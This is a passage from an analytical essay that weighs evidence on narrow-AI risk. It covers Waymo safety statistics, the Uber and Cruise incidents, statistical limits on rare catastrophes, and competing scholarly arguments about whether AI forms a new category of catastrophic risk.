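| **Single vehicle** | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because the driver behind usually causes them and the car in front can do little to prevent them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless cars from every company that files reports, and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes they were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

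### How far the road figures can be trusted

Waymo's employees wrote the peer-reviewed study, and the independent researchers also had to use the company's mileage figures. The crash counts are easier to check, because federal law requires the company to report crashes and Waymo publishes a list of the reports it used.

The choice of human benchmark makes more difference. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Both adjustments are defensible, but they have a large effect. Comparing Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 with Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 1.49 would cut the improvement from 82 to 55 per cent. That comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because its figure includes minor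 injuries that police would seldom hear about, but Waymo's rate is still well below the human one.

Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because many of them have nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty. In the crashes that Jang compared, somebody was injured in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with a passenger raises the first figure to 44 per cent, so by this measure empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap.

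The comparisons also exclude freeways, and Waymo's main cities get little snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that does better than average may still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Crash rates also leave out some failures. In April 2026 one Waymo reportedly drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away, and others entered closed freeway construction zones, according to Atherton. The whole fleet also shares any fault in its software.

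Even so, Waymo's cars very probably crash and injure people less often than human drivers do in the cities studied. These findings do not cover other companies, whose cars were responsible for the two best-known failures.

### Tempe and San Francisco

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had its emergency brake switched off. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report shows that the learned part of the system also failed. The car detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

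A safety driver sat behind the wheel to catch such mistakes, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about automation bias, which the board called complacency. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

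On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. A human driver who had just run somebody over would probably not have moved the car.

Cruise then left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal regulator. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million for incomplete reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The software caused the second injury, but people concealed it, which kept regulators from seeing the danger promptly.

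### How many miles without a death are enough?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to learn anything about them. Suppose deaths happen independently at a rate of F per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is then:

chance of no deaths = e<sup>−F × N</sup>

To say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below F per mile, a company needs a clean record over N miles, where N is large enough that a car with rate F would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. This requires F × N to be about 3, so the distance needed is about 3 ÷ F miles.

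Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in 2016, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the death rate for human drivers has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, automated cars would have to drive between about 215 and 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover 275 million miles.

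The formula applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than showing that it is below some level, requires enough driving to observe about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they don't establish whether its cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The company's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. A fatal crash may also have little to do with the car's driving. In January 2025, one person died in San Francisco when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

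Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless Waymo miles they studied. At the human rate in the same places, Waymo would have been in about 1.1. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes about a third of the time, so this distance is almost useless for judging deaths. Human drivers would have had about 75 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 14, a difference far too large to be luck.

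### Fifteen years without a global catastrophe

The rule works for years as well as miles. Learned models have been in wide use for roughly 15 years, and none has caused a global catastrophe. If the yearly rate had been constant, this record would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it was below 3 ÷ 15, or about 20 per cent. Much lower rates would still be alarming:

| Yearly rate | Chance of 15 clean years | Clean years needed to rule it out |
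|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 5% | 15 |
| **5%** | 47% | 60 |
| **1%** | 86% | 300 |
| **0.1%** | 99% | 3,000 |

A 1 per cent chance each year of an event that kills 10 million people amounts to an average of 100,000 deaths a year, but 15 years would probably pass without such an event whether or not that risk existed. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore very weak evidence that the risk of the largest harms is low.

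The absence of a catastrophe in 15 years is also no evidence that catastrophes are likely. The 20 per cent is an upper limit, and it is high only because 15 years is a short time. The same limit applies to anything that has not happened in 15 years, however unlikely it is. Someone who began by thinking a yearly risk of 1 per cent and a risk of zero equally likely should, after 15 years without a catastrophe, lower the probability of the 1 per cent risk from 50 to about 46 per cent.

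The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The protein models of 2011 could not have designed a working virus, so we can learn little about today's tools from the early years. Driverless cars have a milder form of this problem, because each major software update or move onto freeways makes the miles driven before it less relevant.

Road researchers can partly make up for having few deaths to study by also studying injuries and minor crashes, because many fatal crashes involve the same mistakes at higher speed. The incidents in the databases have no similar connection to a global catastrophe. More data on deepfake scams, for example, would not help anyone estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic, so any figure for that chance has to come from an argument about how one might happen.

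## The arguments for and against a new category of risk

The record so far is weak evidence about the largest harms, so both sides argue mainly from past disasters and imagined future ones. Some writers hold that AI fails in ways engineers and regulators have known about for decades. Others hold that it could let a few people do harm that only a state could do before, or let a state do irreversible harm. Most of these writers discuss AI in general, including chatbots and systems that don't exist yet, so their arguments apply only partly to narrow AI.

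### Old failures in new organisations

The fullest case for continuity comes from Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for how accurately a model sorts cases.) It runs roughly like this:

1. In most major disasters, people inside the organisation knew of the danger and did not act on it.
2. Organisations that build and use AI have the same bad habits.
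3. Safety depends on a whole system of people, rules and machines, so testing a model alone cannot establish it.
4. AI disasters will therefore be failures of a known type, and it is a mistake to treat risk "from AI" as a separate subject.

One of their examples of a bad habit comes from Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal test showed that its bonds would lose value if interest rates rose. The risk department changed the assumptions in its model in response. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

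Many of the cases in earlier sections fit the first premise, since people at Boeing, the Post Office and the Australian government carried on despite warnings. The Flash Crash does not fit, because there is no sign that anyone had warned the seller. One of the AI examples that Kroll and colleagues give is also a poor fit. An American healthcare model chose patients for extra care by using the cost of their treatment to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had spent far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that this choice would cause it. Still, a clerk who ranked patients by their bills would have made the same mistake, so this kind of failure was not new, even though there was no warning.

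The conclusion is harder to accept, because similar causes do not imply a similar maximum harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, attribute the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people, to a procedural failure and poor maintenance. Anthrax very rarely spreads from person to person. The same lapse at a laboratory holding a contagious pathogen could have killed millions, and investigators would have found the same cause.

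Kroll and colleagues also define an "AI system" to include the people, incentives and institutions around the software. No harm can then come from AI by itself, so their fourth step is partly true by definition.

### How breaking a safety rule becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and called what she found the normalisation of deviance. An organisation departs from one of its safety standards and nothing bad happens. After enough repetitions, its staff regard the departure as normal. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, trace this drift through *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. They describe four mechanisms:

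- Pressure to produce makes safety checks look like delays, until people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous.
- Each success looks like proof that the practice is safe.
- Division of labour keeps information away from the people who could act on it.
- Regulators grow close to the companies they oversee and stop checking independently.

On earlier shuttle flights, NASA's engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because the forecast was below freezing. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Operators at Three Mile Island had long used informal, unreported workarounds for small faults.

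This account doesn't assume bad faith, since the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe. It explains how decent people end up running a system that they had reason to know was unfit. But it can't show how dangerous drift is, because Barkett and his co-authors chose cases that had ended in disaster. They say that the cases establish how drift works and "not how often" it ends in failure.

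To see why this matters, take 1,000 organisations that have ten disasters between them, nine of which follow a period of drift. Here are two ways that could happen:

| | Drift is common | Drift is rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisations that drifted** | 900 | 100 |
| **Disasters among them** | 9 (1 per cent) | 9 (9 per cent) |
| **Organisations that did not drift** | 100 | 900 |
| **Disasters among them** | 1 (1 per cent) | 1 (0.1 per cent) |

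In the first column drift makes no difference, and in the second it makes a disaster about 80 times more likely. Someone who read only the ten accident reports could not tell which column was correct. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in every industry it examined, including oil, rail and healthcare. That supports the claim that drift is common, but the more common drift is, the weaker the evidence that it makes disasters more likely when it is found before one.

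Better evidence would include organisations that did not fail. Kroll and colleagues mention the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which checks work on submarine hulls. Since it began, the only submarine lost in an accident has been the *Scorpion*, after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. This record is more informative than another accident report because it covers a whole fleet, though one loss is very little evidence.

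Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to companies that build general-purpose AI, but concede that what is publicly known about these companies could also describe organisations that are learning. They suggest that a company is probably learning if its safety rules change after new safety information, and probably drifting if the rules loosen whenever a competitor releases something. The same test would work for a maker of flight software or a welfare agency.

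The paper also agrees in part with people who think AI is different. It warns that a large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to recover from it or work out what had happened. Aviation became safer because investigators could study each crash while other aircraft kept flying. If the first AI failure could end that process, knowing its causes from older disasters would help little.

### Normal technology and resilience

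The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from the history of technology that AI's risks are continuous with those of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, which gives regulators time to act. As evidence, they cite about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or fare, such as scoring criminal defendants, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

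Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The tool did well on old records, which in effect already contained the answer, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They use this example to explain why careful organisations avoid complex models. But caution did not stop hospitals from using this tool before the flaw came to light.

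Lavender is a more serious counterexample. If the Israeli officers' account is right, the army approved the use of a learned model to choose people to kill, and did so within weeks of going to war. Narayanan and Kapoor say that military AI is a concern but leave it out of their essay. That limit is fair for an essay, but a general conclusion about catastrophe has to include war.

The policy they recommend is resilience, which they take from earlier writers on technology law as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It means preparing before anything goes wrong so that the damage stays limited. They sort the measures into four groups:

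1. Protecting institutions that help a society to cope with any shock, such as a free press.
2. Building the knowledge needed for good policy, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts in government.
3. Taking steps that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Spreading AI widely, through open models and competition, so that defenders have it too.

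They think people with very different fears could agree on the first three. The fourth is controversial because it conflicts with nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They object that nonproliferation makes many users depend on a few models, which is the monoculture problem again. Their opponents reply that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is public.

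Earlier cases support the general approach of limiting damage without having to predict the particular fault. A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in E-mini prices in 2010, and cutting off power to some customers in Ohio could have contained the 2003 blackout.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They say attackers may well use AI, but that this no more makes bioterrorism an AI risk than using the internet makes it an internet risk. Restricting dangerous materials works whichever tool the attacker used. This is mostly persuasive, since past attackers failed at production and delivery. But protein design software did create a gap in DNA screening, which is the kind of defence they recommend, and suppliers had to make a change specifically for AI to patch it.

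They are most sceptical about a different danger, an AI system that turns against its users. They call that risk speculative, meaning that more research might show its true probability to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the doubt. But they call the risk from biological weapons real, so readers who cite the essay against all talk of catastrophe are overextending its argument.

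### More people with the means to kill

Hendrycks and colleagues make the best-known argument that malicious use of AI could cause a global catastrophe. For biological weapons, its premises are:

1. An engineered disease could be deadlier or more contagious than natural ones.
2. The chance of an attack is proportional to the number of people able to make such a disease.
3. AI could multiply that number many times.
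4. A contagious disease spreads faster than defenders can respond.

The fourth premise has good support. Hendrycks and colleagues note that about half of Europeans and a quarter of Americans caught the omicron variant of COVID-19 within 100 days of its discovery. The first premise is plausible but unproven. The 2025 assessment by the US National Academies found that design tools could do only a small part of the work.

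The second premise is the weak one. The overview cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. The number of successful attacks to expect each year is:

people able to try × share who try × chance that an attempt succeeds

If one person in 100,000 tried an attack each year and one attempt in 100 succeeded (both figures are invented), 30,000 experts would produce a successful attack about once in 330 years. If AI raised the number of capable people to three million and the newcomers were as good as the experts, there would be a successful attack every three or four years. But if the newcomers succeeded only a hundredth as often as the experts, the rate would only double, to about one in 170 years. The outcome depends almost entirely on how well beginners do the physical work, and counting people alone means assuming that they do it as well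 as experts.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that the cost of making DNA halves about every 15 months, which would make it 256 times cheaper after ten years. That trend would make attacks easier whether or not AI improved, so it supports their worry about attacks more than it supports attributing the danger to AI.

Their evidence is one real case, Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, and one scenario they label hypothetical. They describe all 5,800 injuries in the attack as serious, though most were mild. In the scenario, extremists lack the expertise to make a virus until a biotechnology company's model leaks. The model designs the virus and tells them how to produce and spread it, and millions die. The model thus removes every obstacle that defeated Aum Shinrikyo. The scenario is useful for showing what would have to be true for such an attack to succeed, but it isn't evidence that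 any of it is true. A model that can both design a virus and write instructions for producing it would also not be purely narrow AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, go further and give narrow AI its own class of global risks. They sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is acting, and argue that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level of power. This helpfully corrects the idea that only superhuman AI could be dangerous, but a catastrophe can be included in the classification without being likely. Chin complains that writers usually describe the risk of human extinction from AI vaguely, without the steps that lead from today's systems to the disaster.

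### A government that nobody can remove

Surveillance could cause a different kind of global harm. Dictatorships need many people to watch, guard and punish everybody else, and those people can refuse. Dictatorships are also vulnerable when the dictator dies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both limits by doing the work of officials and by giving a regime continuity beyond a single ruler's lifetime. A small group might then keep power indefinitely.

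Control would not have to be perfect for this to matter. If a regime has the same chance of losing power every year, its prospects are:

| Yearly chance of losing power | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|
| **5 per cent** | 0.6 per cent |
| **2 per cent** | 13 per cent |
| **0.5 per cent** | 61 per cent |

A tenfold fall in the yearly chance of a regime being overthrown makes it about 100 times more likely to survive for a century. Some injustices, such as Britain's slave trade, have also ended without a revolution because public pressure changed the minds of people in power. Surveillance that silenced critics early would block that kind of reform as well as revolt.

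The evidence from Xinjiang supports only part of this. The police platform let officials watch far more people, but it also created work for them, which counts against the idea that a ruler would need only a handful of people. No case shows what would happen when a ruler dies, and software does not choose a successor or make the generals obey one. Foreign enemies have also brought down many dictatorships, and better surveillance at home would not stop them. Such a regime could become a global catastrophe only if it dominated other countries or if many countries developed similar regimes.

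Neither measure of catastrophe used so far would count a century of dictatorship if it killed few people. Chin defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, which would include a permanent world dictatorship. Such a dictatorship is still hypothetical, and the available narrow systems are far from able to bring it about.

### Incentives, and harms that add up

Zwetsloot and Dafoe named nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict as areas where AI could be destabilising without an accident or misuse. Deterrence works because a country expects its rival to strike back with whatever weapons survive a first strike. Software that finds hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers in sensor data would weaken that expectation. If a country has 100 hidden missiles and its rival can find half, 50 survive a first strike, but only one survives if better software lets the rival find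 99. The country with the hidden missiles then has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, even though the software on both sides works as intended and neither side wants a war.

Fear of a first strike is as old as nuclear missiles, so the route to harm would be familiar. The harm could easily exceed the threshold for a global catastrophe. No war has started this way. Deterrence would depend as much on what governments believed the software could do as on what it could do.

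The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether a catastrophe has to be an event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Decisive risks fit the usual view of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", a phrase she quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In accumulative risks, smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

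Any test that examines one case at a time could miss this. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of strength, such as trust in courts and working infrastructure, and breaks down at 40. Ten harms a year each remove half a point, and repairs restore three points a year. The society loses two points a year and breaks down after 30 years and 300 harms. Each harm used up less than 1 per cent of the original 60-point margin, so an investigator who assessed each one separately would have been correct to conclude that it was not catastrophic.

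But if repairs restored five points a year instead of three, the same 300 harms would cause no cumulative damage. The argument therefore depends on how fast societies repair damage, which can't be determined by counting harms. Michigan reviewed its false fraud findings and Australia refunded its false debts, though both took years. Nobody has measured a threshold for a whole society, which makes the theory hard to test.

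The financial crisis of 2008 comes closest to a real case of small harms accumulating into a catastrophe. No single bad loan was a disaster, but together the loans did more damage than any other financial case considered here. Software played only a secondary part, so the crisis is evidence that such accumulation can happen, but not that narrow AI is causing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about slow harms and consider them more important than sudden ones. They object that Kasirzadeh's version still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they fear companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They also doubt that these harms would threaten humanity's existence.

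### The replies on each side

Both sides cite the same disasters. Kroll and colleagues criticise an earlier paper by Hendrycks, among other works, for treating AI as completely new. That criticism does not fit Hendrycks's 2023 overview well, because one of its four main risks is organisational failure, which it illustrates with *Challenger*, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

The papers explain the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters differently. Hendrycks and colleagues say that both happened without much competitive pressure, since the space race had died down and Chernobyl was a state project. Barkett and colleagues blame the pressure of NASA's slipping launch schedule. Kroll and colleagues add that Soviet leaders wanted reactors built quickly, and that Chernobyl's safety test ran late into the night because nearby factories needed power to meet their quotas. These accounts are compatible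 if a deadline can create the same pressure as a competitor. In that case, ending a race between AI companies would remove only some of the pressure.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue more convincingly that people understand nuclear reactors far better than learned models. Their example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently. Kroll and colleagues answer that ordinary software has always surprised its makers, and that fuller testing would have caught some famous processor faults. However, nobody can test every position in Go, and KataGo has no written rule for an engineer to read and correct. Faults in learned models do seem to be hidden in a new way, but this one led only to lost games.

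The table separates the evidence for each main claim from the part that remains a scenario:

| Claim | Cases that support it | Still a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisations drift into disaster** | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX | AI developers drifting to a similar end |
| **Ordinary defences will cope** | Trading pauses, DNA screening | Containing a first attack on a global scale |
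| **AI lets more people kill on a large scale** | The Tokyo attack, the drug-design test | Beginners succeeding at the physical work |
| **AI could make a dictatorship permanent** | Surveillance in Xinjiang | Ruling without many officials |
| **Small harms add up to collapse** | The 2008 crisis, in part | A threshold for a whole society |

More cases support continuity with past failures, but this is partly because anyone who warns of something unprecedented has no past cases to point to. Kroll and colleagues accept that not experiencing problems does not guarantee their absence.

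### Facts, and the meaning of "new category"

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Laboratory trials could show how well beginners do at the physical work. Studies of organisations that drifted without a disaster would show how dangerous drift is. Researchers could track how many officials a surveillance state needs for each person it watches, or how long institutions take to recover from a scandal.

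Other disagreements would remain however much evidence there was. If a small group used protein design software to make a new virus, a DNA supplier had ignored warnings about its screening, and 20 million people died, Kroll and colleagues could call it an old kind of organisational failure. Narayanan and Kapoor could call it bioterrorism that better screening would have stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues could call it an AI catastrophe. They could agree on every fact and still choose different descriptions, because the first classifies disasters by cause, the second by remedy, and the third by what made the harm possible.

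The four questions used here combine these meanings, so a case can be new in one sense but not in another. The first question is about the route to harm, which matters most to Kroll and colleagues. The second and third are about scale and who can cause the harm, the main concerns of Hendrycks and colleagues. The fourth is about whether safeguards fail, which Narayanan and Kapoor would give the most weight.

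The choice of words still affects who has to act. Lawmakers will look first at the companies that sell DNA if the deaths from the imagined virus count as bioterrorism, and at the developers of the design software if the deaths count as an AI catastrophe. A government could regulate both, and the supplier's ignored warnings would matter under either name.
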